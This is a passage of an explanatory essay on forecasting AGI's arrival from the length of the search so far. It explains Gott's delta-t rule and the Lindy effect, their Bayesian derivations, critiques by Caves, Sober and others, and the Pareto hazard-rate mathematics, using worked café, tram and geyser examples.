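# Predicting when AGI arrives from how long it has been sought: the Lindy effect and Gott's delta-t rule

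## What the delta-t rule and the Lindy effect say

The delta-t rule and the Lindy effect are ways of estimating how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the delta-t rule in 1993. The Lindy effect began as show-business folklore and took its present form in books by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Some forecasters apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people. Researchers have sought AGI for about seventy years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field of AI. If they have not yet succeeded, can we estimate from the length of the search alone how much longer they will need?

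Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing in part that human cognition is not really general. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test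 exists. Anyone who forecasts AGI from elapsed time therefore has to assume that it has not yet arrived under the definition they are using.

### The terms

In 2026, a café that opened in 2020 has an *age* of six years. Its *remaining time* is the time from now until it closes, which nobody yet knows. If it closes in 2029, the remaining time is three years. For a goal that people have not yet reached, the age runs from when they began trying, which may be long before they named it. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, and to a group of researchers who came up with it again a few years later. By then, the goal was already more than forty years old.

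A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives an example with urns and balls, adapted here to raffle tickets. One tub holds tickets numbered 1 to 10, and another holds tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks a tub at random, so the prior for the 10-ticket tub is 50%, and draws ticket number 7. The chance of drawing that ticket is 1 in 10 from the 10-ticket tub and 1 in 1,000 from the other. The odds are now 100 to 1 in favor of the 10-ticket tub, a posterior of about 99%.

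The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something ends now, given that it has not ended yet. For people, it is the death rate at a given age. *A Unifying Theory of Aging and Mortality* (2024) approximates this rate for American men in the 2010s with a simple formula. Under that formula, the rate doubles roughly every eight years, from about 0.17% a year at age 40 to about 5% at age 80.

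The *survival function* gives the probability that something lasts beyond a given time. It can be calculated from the hazard rate, because surviving a period means surviving every moment of it. The same formula for American men gives a 40-year-old about a 55% chance of living past 80.

### The rule as a formula

The delta-t rule needs a single input, the age A. The chance that the end comes within the next x years is

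x / (x + A)

The café is six years old, so the rule gives it a chance of 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, of closing within two years. Its chance of closing within six years is 6/(6 + 6), or 50%. Under the rule, the median remaining time always equals the current age. The rest of the forecast looks like this.

| Remaining time is at most | For the six-year-old café | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 of the age | 8 weeks | 2.5% |
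| 1/3 of the age | 2 years | 25% |
| the age | 6 years | 50% |
| 3 times the age | 18 years | 75% |
| 9 times the age | 54 years | 90% |
| 39 times the age | 234 years | 97.5% |

Gott usually quotes intervals, which follow from these rows. There is a 50% chance that the remaining time is between a third of the age and three times the age, and a 95% chance that it is between 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age. *Against the Copernicans* (Brian 2007) gives a formula for any range, which it takes from Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland. The chance that the remaining time is between a and b times the age is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Setting a to zero and b to x/A gives the formula above.

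The intervals are very wide. The café's 95% interval runs from eight weeks to 234 years, a factor of 1,521, so it is of little practical use. The median is more informative, but it changes as the café ages. In 2026 the median closing date is 2032. If the café is still open in 2032, it will be twelve years old and the median closing date will be 2044, so each year of survival moves the median two years later. Over the same six years, the chance of closing within the next twelve months falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13. The rule implies a hazard rate of 1/A, which falls as the thing gets older, whereas the death rate of grown men rises with age.

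### Gott at the Berlin Wall

Gott thought of the rule on a summer holiday in 1969, between graduating from Harvard and starting astrophysics research at Princeton. He visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. As Gott (1997) tells it in *A grim reckoning*, he had no special knowledge of relations between East and West, but he thought there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. Since he had not come to see the wall go up or come down, he assumed that his visit was as likely to fall in one part of the wall's life as in another. This assumption is the *temporal Copernican principle*, named after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not at the center of the universe.

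Gott then divided the wall's life, whatever its length, into quarters. There was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle two. At the start of that middle half, one quarter of the wall's life was over and three quarters remained, so its future was three times as long as its past. At the end of the middle half, three quarters were over and one remained, so its future was a third as long as its past. The wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend before leaving that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years.

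The wall came down in November 1989, twenty years later and inside the interval. The formula gave a 20/28, or 71%, chance that it would be gone within twenty years. The wall lasted longer than the median forecast of eight more years, but not surprisingly long.

This is weak evidence for the rule. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so one hit is about as informative as one coin toss. There is also a selection effect, because this success led Gott to write up the method, according to Ferris's 1999 *New Yorker* article *How to Predict Everything*. If the wall had fallen in 1970, the forecast might never have become widely known.

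Gott's paper, "Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects", appeared in *Nature* in May 1993. In it he switched from 50% confidence to the 95% that scientists more often use. If the observer is in the middle 95% of a thing's life, then between 1/40 and 39/40 of that life has passed, so its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott applied this to human spaceflight, then 32 years old, and got a future of between ten months and 1,248 years. For *Homo sapiens*, at about 200,000 years, the result was between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The forecast for our species made the argument notorious. Gott later applied the rule to something people were still waiting for, a World Series win by the Chicago White Sox, which is closer to how forecasters use it for AGI.

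Gott's rule is for someone who knows little about a thing except its age and who came across it at no particular moment. Gott wrote that it fails at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. It fails for the same reason at the café's opening party. Gott also would not use it to predict a person's lifespan when better information is available, such as records of how long other people have lived.

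### From Lindy's delicatessen to Taleb

The Lindy effect has a more complicated history. In 1964 Albert Goldman published a piece called "Lindy's Law" in *The New Republic*, about the comedians who met each night at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, to discuss show-business news. They believed that a comedian has a limited stock of material, so one who takes a weekly television show uses it up and seldom lasts beyond the first season, while one who sticks to specials and guest appearances can last for decades.

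Mandelbrot reused the name in 1982, in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature*, for a claim that sounds different. He wrote that however much work a person has produced, it will "on the average continue for an equal additional amount". The more a poet has already published, the more the poet should expect to add.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls this the first clear statement of the effect, and doubts in a footnote that Goldman or the regulars at Lindy's meant the same principle. The doubt looks justified, because Goldman thought each appearance used up some of a comedian's fixed supply, leaving less for the future, whereas Mandelbrot took a poet's large past output as a sign of more to come.

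Taleb's *Antifragile* (2012) made the idea widely known and applied it much more broadly, to everything "non-perishable", such as books and technologies, whose lifespan has no natural upper limit. A book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, the expectation rises to another fifty. Taleb also says that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", but this doesn't match the example, in which ten years of survival raise the expectation only from forty years to fifty. For people, food and other perishable things, each day that passes reduces the expected time remaining.

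The effect has no agreed definition. In the *broad* sense, it is only the claim that remaining time tends to rise with age, and Ord notes that this is all Taleb officially claims. In the *narrow* sense, remaining time is proportional to age, and in the best-known version equal to it. That version could refer to the mean remaining time, which Mandelbrot's "on the average" suggests, or to the median, but the two cannot both always equal the age. If the mean always does, the median is about 0.41 times the age, which for the café is two and a half years instead of six.

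### How the two ideas relate

Gott's argument starts from where the moment of observation falls within a thing's lifetime, and it works the same way for a wall, a species or a café. The Lindy effect, at least as Mandelbrot and Taleb present it, is a claim about how the lifetimes of a kind of thing are distributed, so it can be true of one kind and false of another. It is false of adult humans and of the atoms of any one radioactive isotope. The atoms' hazard rate never changes, so an atom that has lasted a thousand years has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that has just formed.

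The delta-t rule and the Lindy effect give identical numbers in one case, when the median remaining time for some kind of thing equals its age, at every age. Ord shows that lifetimes must then follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of reaching three times the present age is 1/3, the chance of reaching four times is 1/4, and so on. The six-year-old café therefore has a 1/3 chance of still being open at eighteen. The delta-t rule gives it a 12/(12 + 6) chance of closing in the next twelve years, or 2/3, which leaves the same 1/3 chance of staying open. Gott never mentions Lindy, and Ord believes that nobody had set out the mathematical connection before.

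The delta-t rule and the Lindy effect can give the same numbers, but they are open to different objections. A critic can challenge a delta-t forecast by arguing that the present moment is special, or that we know more than the age. For AGI, the question is whether we are living at an unusual point in the search. To challenge a Lindy forecast, a critic can collect data on lifetimes and check, for example, whether old books outlast new ones. For AGI, the relevant data are how long people have had to wait for other things they set out to achieve.

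## How the delta-t rule is derived, and whether it can predict

Gott gave two derivations of the delta-t rule, assuming that nothing is special about the present moment and that we know nothing about a thing except its age. The physicist Carlton Caves argues that both derivations contain mistakes, though he does not claim that the rule is false. They disagree about what a forecaster has to assume before using the rule, and therefore about whether seventy years of unsuccessful AGI research can support a forecast on their own.

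### From a random moment to a formula

Let T be the total lifetime of something and A its age when someone observes it. Under the temporal Copernican principle, the observation is equally likely to fall at any point between the beginning and the end. So for any fraction f, the probability that A is at most fT is f.

The rest is rearrangement. If the age is at most f times the lifetime, then the lifetime is at least A/f, and the remaining time is at least A/f − A. Write Y for 1/f − 1, so that f equals 1/(1 + Y). Then

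probability that the remaining time is at least Y × A = 1/(1 + Y)

If f is 1/3, there is a 1/3 chance that today falls in the first third of the six-year-old café's life. In that case, at least two-thirds of its life remains, so the café will last at least twelve more years, twice its current age.

The lifetime T has dropped out, so the derivation uses no information about how long cafés last. This makes the rule convenient but also suspicious. The premise gives probabilities for the age given the lifetime, but a forecast needs probabilities for the lifetime given the age, and getting from one to the other requires a prior for the lifetime. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) credits this objection to P. Buch, who raised it in a 1994 letter to *Nature*. Buch also worked out which prior would produce Gott's rule and thought it unreasonable, but Gott replied that it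 was the right prior.

### The tram problem

That prior is the Jeffreys prior, which Harold Jeffreys recommended for a positive quantity of unknown size. It makes the probability density of T proportional to 1/T, so it gives equal weight to every order of magnitude. A lifetime between 1 and 10 years gets the same weight as one between 10 and 100 years.

Gott explains the prior with a puzzle that Jeffreys published in 1939. A traveler in a foreign town of unknown size sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1 upward. The prior gives the same weight to a total between 100 and 200, between 200 and 400, between 400 and 800, and so on, since each range is a doubling. But in a town with twice as many trams, the traveler is half as likely to see number 100. Each range therefore has half the probability of the one before (1/2, 1/4,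 1/8 and so on). The town has a 50% chance of having 200 trams or more, and a 10% chance of having 1,000 or more.

For lifetimes, the age A takes the place of the tram number. The prior for a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T. The *likelihood*, meaning the probability of this age given the lifetime, is also proportional to 1/T, because the age is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. Multiplying them gives a posterior proportional to 1/T² for lifetimes longer than A, and zero for shorter ones. For the probabilities to add up to 1, the density must be A/T², so the probability of a lifetime of at least N is A/N. The café's chance of reaching eighteen is 6/18, or 1/3, the same as before.

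A forecaster who waits a few years can either apply the rule afresh or update the old forecast, and the two results ought to agree. Monton and Roush argued in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001) that certain versions of Gott's argument are incompatible with Bayesian updating. But Monton and Kierland showed in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006) that both methods give the same numbers in the version with the Jeffreys prior. At six years old, the café has a 1/2 chance of reaching twelve and a 1/4 chance of reaching twenty-four. If it reaches twelve, its updated chance of reaching twenty-four is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2, which is the same chance the rule gives a twelve-year-old café.

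The Jeffreys prior is not strictly a probability distribution, because it gives equal weight to infinitely many orders of magnitude, and those weights cannot add up to 1. Buch objected to this. Gott answered that the posterior does add up to 1, which is what matters for a forecast, and Caves agrees with him on this point.

Monton and Kierland think the best argument for this prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a process lasts minutes or years. The forecaster reads "10 minutes" on a clock, makes a forecast, and then notices that the clock shows "10 years". Knowing nothing about the scale, the forecaster would keep the same numbers and change only the unit. Stretching all lifetimes by a factor k must then leave the shape of the prior unchanged, so the density at kT must be 1/k times the density at T. Only a prior proportional to 1/T has this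 property. Jaynes's proof also requires that the forecast not depend on the date of the observation.

Gott's own argument for the prior is weaker. He says any observer could use it, and that if all observers did, their results would agree with the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland point out that this argument is circular for anyone who wants independent support for that principle.

Arguments from ignorance often give conflicting answers because we can describe the same unknown in several ways. The statistician Steven Goodman made this objection to Gott in 1994, as Sober reports in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003). Someone who does not know a lifetime in years does not know its square root either, but spreading probability evenly over the lifetime gives different forecasts from spreading it evenly over the square root. The Jeffreys prior avoids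 this inconsistency, because giving equal weight to each order of magnitude of a lifetime also gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of its square root. It handles another ambiguity less well, which is whether it is a prior for all the cafés that ever open or only for the ones open now.

### Caves's objection

Nelson (2009), in *How and how not to make predictions with temporal copernicanism*, sets up the problem so that a forecaster using the delta-t rule knows that a process is under way and that it began a time t ago. Caves argues that the Copernican principle is useful to someone who knows only that the process is under way, and irrelevant once they learn how long ago it began.

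In one of his examples, captors will start a 30-minute timer at some point in the next day, and poison gas will fill their prisoner's room when it runs out. They drug the prisoner, who wakes to find the timer running. Before reading it, the prisoner is equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes, so the uniform premise is correct. The timer shows that 20 minutes have passed. The delta-t rule gives a 50% chance of at least 20 more minutes, but the prisoner has exactly 10.

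Gott would not use the rule here, because the prisoner knows the total lifetime. But the same thing happens when the lifetime is uncertain. For example, if a town gets two new cafés every year, one that will last exactly four years and one that will last exactly twelve, then at any time four short-lived cafés and twelve long-lived ones are open.

| Age of the café | Number open | Number that will last at least as long again |
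|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 4 years | 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 years | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 12 years | 6 | 0 |
| All ages | 16 | 8 |

Of the sixteen open cafés, half will last at least as long again as they have already been open, as the rule predicts. This holds for any mix of lifetimes if cafés open at a steady rate, because half of the open cafés are always in the first half of their lives. Someone who picks an open café at random without learning its age can therefore rely on the rule. But someone who knows the age should look only at cafés of that age, and the rule is right about just one of the four age groups.

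Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes this argument with diagrams of what he calls a Copernican ensemble, a large collection of similar things with random starting times. For a member of unknown age, the rule holds whatever the prior for lifetimes, but it predicts nothing, because there is no age to multiply. Learning the age narrows the collection down to things that started on the same date and have not yet ended. Their future depends only on how long such things last:

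probability that the remaining time is at least Y × A = S((1 + Y) × A) / S(A)

Here S is the survival function under the prior. The forecast is the prior with every lifetime shorter than A removed, which a forecaster would have reached without the Copernican principle. To press the point, Caves offered Gott bets on individual dogs of known age, and Gott declined.

Caves also objects to the Bayesian derivation, even though it starts from a prior. A three-year-old café in the same town illustrates his objection. Half of the cafés that open are the four-year kind, so the derivation starts with a 50% prior for each kind. It then treats the café's age as three times as likely for the four-year kind, because a year is three times as large a share of a four-year life as of a twelve-year life. This gives a 75% chance that the café will close within a year. But the town has as many three-year-old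 cafés of one kind as of the other, so the true chance is 50%.

The calculation is mistaken because its prior describes all cafés that open, while its likelihood applies only to cafés that are open at the time of the visit. Twelve-year cafés are three times as common among those, because each stays open three times as long. Correcting the prior for this cancels the difference in likelihoods and gives even odds.

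The same correction applies to any prior. Finding something in progress multiplies the prior for its lifetime T by T, which cancels the likelihood of 1/T and leaves the original prior, restricted to lifetimes longer than the present age. The delta-t rule needs a posterior proportional to 1/T², so the original prior must also be proportional to 1/T². The Jeffreys prior gives no forecast, because its weight above the present age is infinite.

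Caves shows that a 1/T² prior is the natural choice for someone who knows of no time scale in either the past or the future, since it is the only prior that keeps its form when past and future are stretched by the same factor. Multiplying it by T gives the Jeffreys prior. So the delta-t rule follows if we apply the Jeffreys prior to things in progress, but not if we apply it to everything of that kind that ever exists.

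### Home towns and unknown decay rates

Gott replies to Buch and Caves by changing the tram problem so that the traveler sees tram 100 in their own home town. More people come from large towns than from small ones, so home towns tend to have more trams than towns picked at random. This extra weight, proportional to the number of trams n, seems to cancel the likelihood of 1/n, as in the café example.

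Gott agrees that it does if the traveler knows how town sizes are distributed. Suppose the share of towns with n trams is proportional to e^(−λn) and the traveler knows λ. Seeing tram 100 then only rules out totals below 100. If the traveler does not know λ, Gott gives λ a Jeffreys prior and averages over its possible values. The number of trams in a home town then has a prior of 1/n, the likelihood is 1/n as before, and there is again an even chance of 200 trams or more.

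The calculation is correct, but its result depends on the order of the steps. Gott works out the sizes of home towns separately for each λ and then averages, so having a home town doesn't count as evidence about whether towns in general are large. That is reasonable for home towns, since everyone has one, but less reasonable for cafés. If cafés seldom last long, someone who walks down a street at random will often find none open, so finding one open is some evidence that cafés last. Including this evidence restores Caves's factor in full.

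Nick Bostrom, whom Monton and Kierland cite, says that leaving it out would be justified if the forecaster were convinced that they could not have looked before the thing began or after it ended. Few things meet this condition. The Berlin Wall does not, because Gott could have visited Berlin in 1960, before the wall was built.

Gott makes a similar argument about decaying atoms. Caves gives the example of an atom that has been excited for fifteen minutes, of a kind that stays excited for twenty minutes on average. The delta-t rule gives it a 20% chance of staying excited for another hour, but the true chance is about 5%, whatever the atom's age. Gott accepts that the rule fails when we know the decay rate. He would use it when we don't, because an atom that has lasted a long time is then more likely to be of a slow-decaying kind. He says he uses the Jeffreys prior because he doesn't know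 the time scale, not because he thinks there isn't one.

The delta-t formula can also be reached through Laplace's rule of succession. Pisaturo (2009), in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, calls Gott's arguments "flawed and contradictory", but finds one of his conclusions plausible and mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule. That rule covers repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, and treats every possible chance as equally likely at the start. After n successes in n trials, the probability that the next m trials will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each day that the café stays open counts as a success, then after six years (2,190 days) its chance of staying open for another two (730 days) is 2,191/2,921, or 75%, the same figure that the delta-t rule gives.

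The rule of succession has a bad reputation, partly because of cases like coin tossing. After one toss that lands heads, it gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next. This is silly for an ordinary coin, because we know a lot about how coins behave, but sensible for a strange device that might always give the same result. Pisaturo also proposes a standard for deciding whether to measure how long a thing has lasted by time, population or something else. An AGI forecaster, for example, could count either years of research or the number of researchers.

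Monton and Kierland answer Caves more directly. They argue that nothing in Gott's argument requires the prior to cover everything of a kind that ever exists. A forecaster can apply the prior to things in progress, in which case it already includes the factor of T. They find Jaynes's argument reasonable for a prior applied this way, but admit that rationality does not require the choice.

They also point out that Caves makes his own assumption, that starting times are spread evenly through history. If we knew that every café that ever existed was open now, long-lived cafés would not be over-represented and the factor of T would disappear. The objection is fair, though it doesn't help Gott much. It means that a forecaster needs to know something about starting times as well as lifetimes.

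### Two geysers

Monton and Kierland support the basic idea behind the rule with a story. A visitor to Geyser Intergalactic Park, who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt, comes across two of them. Clocks beside them show that the first has been erupting for 10 minutes and the second for 10 years. The visitor would make the same forecast for both if there were no clocks. Given the clock readings, the visitor would not be surprised if the first geyser stopped within a few minutes, but arriving just in time for the end of the second eruption would be remarkable. The visitor should therefore expect the second to keep erupting longer. Monton and Kierland call this kind of change in a forecast a *Gott-like shift*.

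Monton and Kierland also use the park to work out what makes a moment special. A ranger takes the visitor to see a geyser shoot purple liquid, which happens exactly once during each eruption. They would still apply the rule at this special moment, because the visitor does not know whether it comes early or late in the eruption. They would not apply it on a tour bus that brings visitors to see an eruption begin. After ten minutes, the passengers have learned nothing about whether geyser eruptions usually last an hour or many years, because the tour would have shown them the first ten minutes in either case.

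So a moment is special in the relevant sense only if the way the observer came to it makes an early or a late stage more likely. A forecaster who wants to dismiss the delta-t rule for AGI because AI is now in the news every day would need a reason to think that such attention comes early or late in a search.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, thinks the visitor to the park should make no forecast. He treats the uniform premise as a factual claim, which evidence can refute. For the Berlin Wall when Gott visited, the premise implies that one in forty such barriers will stand for more than another 312 years. Sober doubts that anything like this is true.

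The premise also implies that older species tend to outlast younger ones. Sober contrasts this with evidence that the biologist Leigh Van Valen collected in 1973, which suggests that a genus or family's chance of dying out doesn't change with age. Individual animals usually have less time left as they get older. Sober concludes that only evidence can show which pattern applies. Gott tells us what to believe when we have no data, but Sober expects that most biologists would tell us to collect some.

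Monton and Kierland reply that Gott already lets data override the rule. They are asking what to think before the data arrive, or when there is no way to get any. They argue that if Sober refuses to make a forecast, he should be no more surprised to see a geyser stop after millions of years than after a few seconds. Sober could answer that, for all the visitor knows, nearly every geyser lasts for millions of years and all the geysers in the park are now about to stop. Monton and Kierland say that this is only one of many possibilities, and that in many others the end of the old geyser would be surprising. They concede that Sober's position is not irrational, but think it would be hard to maintain in practice.

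The story is persuasive about which geyser will last longer, but not about the probabilities the delta-t rule assigns. Few people have any intuition about whether a ten-year-old geyser has a 50% chance of lasting ten more years, rather than 30% or 80%. Caves can also accept that comparison between the geysers, because his formula gives the same result whenever the hazard rate under the prior falls with age. The rate will fall if the visitor suspects that some geysers are long-lived and others short-lived.

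Monton and Kierland think part of the intuition may come instead from our assumption that something long-lasting has a durable cause, such as the sturdy construction of the pyramids, and that this cause will keep working. They also accept that the exact rule is often wrong for familiar things. An old marriage is likely to last longer than a new one, but a couple married for forty years does not have a 50% chance of another forty.

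### Two plays

The philosopher Brian Weatherson tried to show that the rule contradicts common sense even when the forecaster has no other data. Suppose play A has been running for 30 weeks and play B for 10. Both plays have then been running at the same time for 10 weeks, and the rule should apply to that joint run as well.

| | True for | Chance that it is still true in 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
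| Play A is running | 30 weeks | 30/50, or 60% |
| Play B is running | 10 weeks | 10/30, or 33% |
| Both plays are running | 10 weeks | 10/30, or 33% |

The chance that play B is still running equals the chance that both plays are, which is possible only if play A is certain to be running whenever play B is. The same is true for any number of weeks, so the rule implies that the older play is certain to last at least as long as the younger one, even though the older play could close tomorrow.

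In the comments under Weatherson's post, one reader argued that anyone who sees both plays running and knows which is older has not observed play A at a random moment, because that moment could not have fallen in the weeks when play A was running alone. Another objected that this would make the rule unusable. Someone who knew only about play A could make a good forecast, this reader said, and it should not become invalid because somebody else has noticed a newer play.

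The second reader gave a better reply, arguing that "both plays are running" cannot have the same kind of prior as each play separately. If the plays close independently, the chance that both are running in 20 weeks is 60% of 33%, or 20%, and the contradiction disappears.

Weatherson replied that any fact is part of some larger combination of facts. If knowing this is enough to block the rule, the rule never applies, and if it isn't, the rule leads to absurd results.

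This means the rule can't be applied to just any fact with a known starting date. The Bayesian version still works, because a forecaster can give priors to the two plays and calculate the rest. But the forecaster then has to decide which facts get their own priors, and ignorance gives no basis for that decision. The decision is easy for plays with separate casts and budgets, but harder for the search for AGI, which also combines two facts, that people are trying to build AGI and that they have not yet succeeded. A prior for the combination may give a different forecast from separate priors for the effort and the success.

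### When there is a known time scale

Caves and Gott agree more than their dispute suggests. Caves calls the rule "your best bet" for anything with no identifiable time scale. In 2000 Gott told The New York Times that it may be the best estimate available when prior information is weak. They disagree about how often those conditions hold. Gott has applied the rule to governments, newspapers and Broadway shows, but Caves thinks most human institutions have obvious time scales, such as a generation or a working life.

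Caves uses the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, to show how much this can matter. Caves compares the delta-t rule's hazard rate of 1/age with a constant rate of 1/60 per year, based on a human lifetime, and with a compromise rate that falls with age more slowly than the delta-t rule's.

| Hazard rate | Chance of 123 more years | Chance of 492 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-t rule | 50% | 20% |
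| Compromise | 31% | 2.9% |
| Constant | 13% | 0.03% |

Caves does not defend these figures, but they show that a rough idea of the time scale is enough to change the long-range forecast by a factor of seven or more.

The economist John Quiggin made the same point about a single observation in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, written as John Q (2007). Labor economists routinely estimate how long unemployment lasts from people who are still out of work, he notes, but they use large samples. With a sample of one, the result depends on which kind of distribution the forecaster chooses, and even a little prior information can change it substantially. For example, space agencies have scheduled human spaceflights for years ahead, so a very early end to human spaceflight is much less likely than the delta-t rule implies. Quiggin advises thinking about the problem rather than relying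 on "an almost valueless statistical inference".

In the comments on Quiggin's post, Weatherson added that giving something a probability of 50% means having reasons to think it as likely as not, which is different from having no idea whether it will happen. By that standard, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of taking at least another seventy years needs a reason to think long searches behave this way.

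## When and why the Lindy effect holds

One reason to expect a long search to continue would be that things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still. Whether they do depends on how the hazard rate changes with age. If it is constant, as it is for the atoms of one isotope, the remaining time does not depend on age. If it falls steadily, the probability of survival takes longer and longer to halve, and Ord notes that both the mean and the median remaining time then rise with age. This is the Lindy effect in the broad sense. It implies that a forty-year-old café has more time left, on average, than a six-year-old one. The narrow sense also gives how much more, but it requires a particular kind of distribution.

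### The Pareto exponent

Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that something of age A reaches a later age t is (A/t)^α. The larger the exponent α, the faster this chance shrinks as t grows. The six-year-old café has a 1/2 chance of reaching twelve if α is 1, as under the delta-t rule, and a 1/4 chance if α is 2. The hazard rate at age t is α/t, so it halves whenever the age doubles.

Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, showed that if the mean remaining time is always p times the age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 + 1/p. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, adapts the proof, which is short. The mean remaining time at age t is the area under the survival function S beyond t, divided by S(t). If it equals p × t, then

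area under S beyond t = p × t × S(t)

If the mean remaining time is p times the age t, differentiating this relation and rearranging gives a hazard rate of (1 + 1/p)/t, which belongs to a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 + 1/p. In Mandelbrot's version of the effect, the mean remaining time equals the age, so p is 1 and the exponent is 2.

Using the median gives a different exponent. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the chance of lasting another q times the present age is 1/(1 + q)^α. If q times the present age is the median remaining time, this chance is 1/2, so α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q). When the median remaining time equals the present age, α is 1.

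The median condition does not strictly imply that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, though Ord writes as if it does. It connects only ages that are doublings of one another, such as 6, 12, 24 and 48, so the survival curve could deviate from a Pareto curve between those ages if the same proportional deviation recurred after each doubling. There is little reason to expect this in practice.

| Exponent | Chance that the six-year-old café reaches twelve | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time |
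|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71% | 18 years | infinite |
| 1 | 50% | 6 years | infinite |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6 years | 3 years |

No exponent makes the mean and the median remaining life of a six-year-old café both equal six years. With an exponent of 2, a few cafés that last for decades raise the mean well above the median, and with an exponent of 1 the mean is infinite. Anyone who expects something to last "as long again" therefore has to specify whether that is the mean or the median. For a seventy-year search, the chance of at least seventy more years is 25% if the mean remaining time equals the age and 50% if the median does.

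The mean is infinite at an exponent of 1 because each doubling of the café's age adds the same amount to it. The years between ages six and twelve add about four years to the mean. The café is half as likely to be open between ages twelve and twenty-four, but that period is twice as long, so it adds about four more years, as does every later doubling.

The mean can be infinite even though every café eventually closes, but an infinite mean is useless for forecasting. If no café could last beyond 6,000 years, the mean remaining time would be 41 years. Raising the limit to six million years would double the mean but leave the median at six years. Ord therefore considers the median safer, and warns that the Lindy effect may hold only within a limited range of ages.

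### Things that get sturdier

Taleb argues that the Lindy effect occurs because some things gain strength from the shocks they survive. A café may learn which dishes sell, win regular customers and pay off its debts, which would make it less likely to close in its tenth year than in its first.

If things get sturdier as they age, that readily explains the broad effect. It explains the narrow effect only if the hazard rate falls in exact inverse proportion to age, and there is no obvious reason why a café's learning should make it fall that way. Ord's main contribution is to show that the Lindy effect can also arise when things do not get sturdier at all.

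### A constant hazard rate that nobody knows

Suppose the café's hazard rate k never changes, but the forecaster does not know it and gives equal probability to every value between zero and some maximum K. If k were known, the chance of lasting beyond time t would be e^(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible values of k gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, e^(−Kt) is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with exponent 1. If K is 1 per year, six years is long enough for this approximation to hold. The café's chance of lasting another six years is then 50.1%, almost exactly the 50% that the delta-t rule gives.

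This happens because survival is evidence of a low hazard rate. A café with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year has a 5% chance of lasting six years, while one with a rate of 0.1 has a 55% chance. A forecaster who initially gave these two rates equal weight should favor the lower one by 11 to 1 after the café survives six years. Averaged over all the possible rates, the forecaster's estimate falls from 0.5 per year on opening day to about 0.16 after six years, and then declines roughly in inverse proportion to the café's age.

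The café's true hazard rate is the same in its sixth year as on opening day, and someone who knew that rate would have made the same forecast throughout. As Ord puts it, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Long survival can be good evidence that something is robust even when surviving has not made it more robust.

Laplace's rule of succession is the same calculation in discrete steps. After n successes in a row, the median number of further successes before the first failure is about n.

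The exponent depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to very low hazard rates. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in *Operations Research* that uses the lengths of strikes as its example, shows that the median remaining time then rises in a straight line with age. The survival function is

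S(t) = (c / (c + t))^a

where a and c describe the gamma distribution. The number a is the exponent, and c works like extra years of age. With a = 1 and c = 4, the median remaining time is ten years for a six-year-old café and forty-four for a forty-year-old one. With a = 2, which gives less weight to very low rates, the medians are about four and eighteen years. So two forecasters can agree that the hazard rate is constant and unknown, and still disagree by a factor of more than two.

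The effect also fades if the hazard rate cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose redevelopment alone closes 2% of cafés a year, so no café's rate is below 0.02. With equal weight on all higher rates up to a large maximum, the estimated rate approaches 0.02 + 1/t. This makes little difference to the six-year-old café, whose median remaining time drops from six years to about five. But a café open for 500 years has a median remaining time of about 32 years, and no café's can exceed 35.

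### When the fragile drop out

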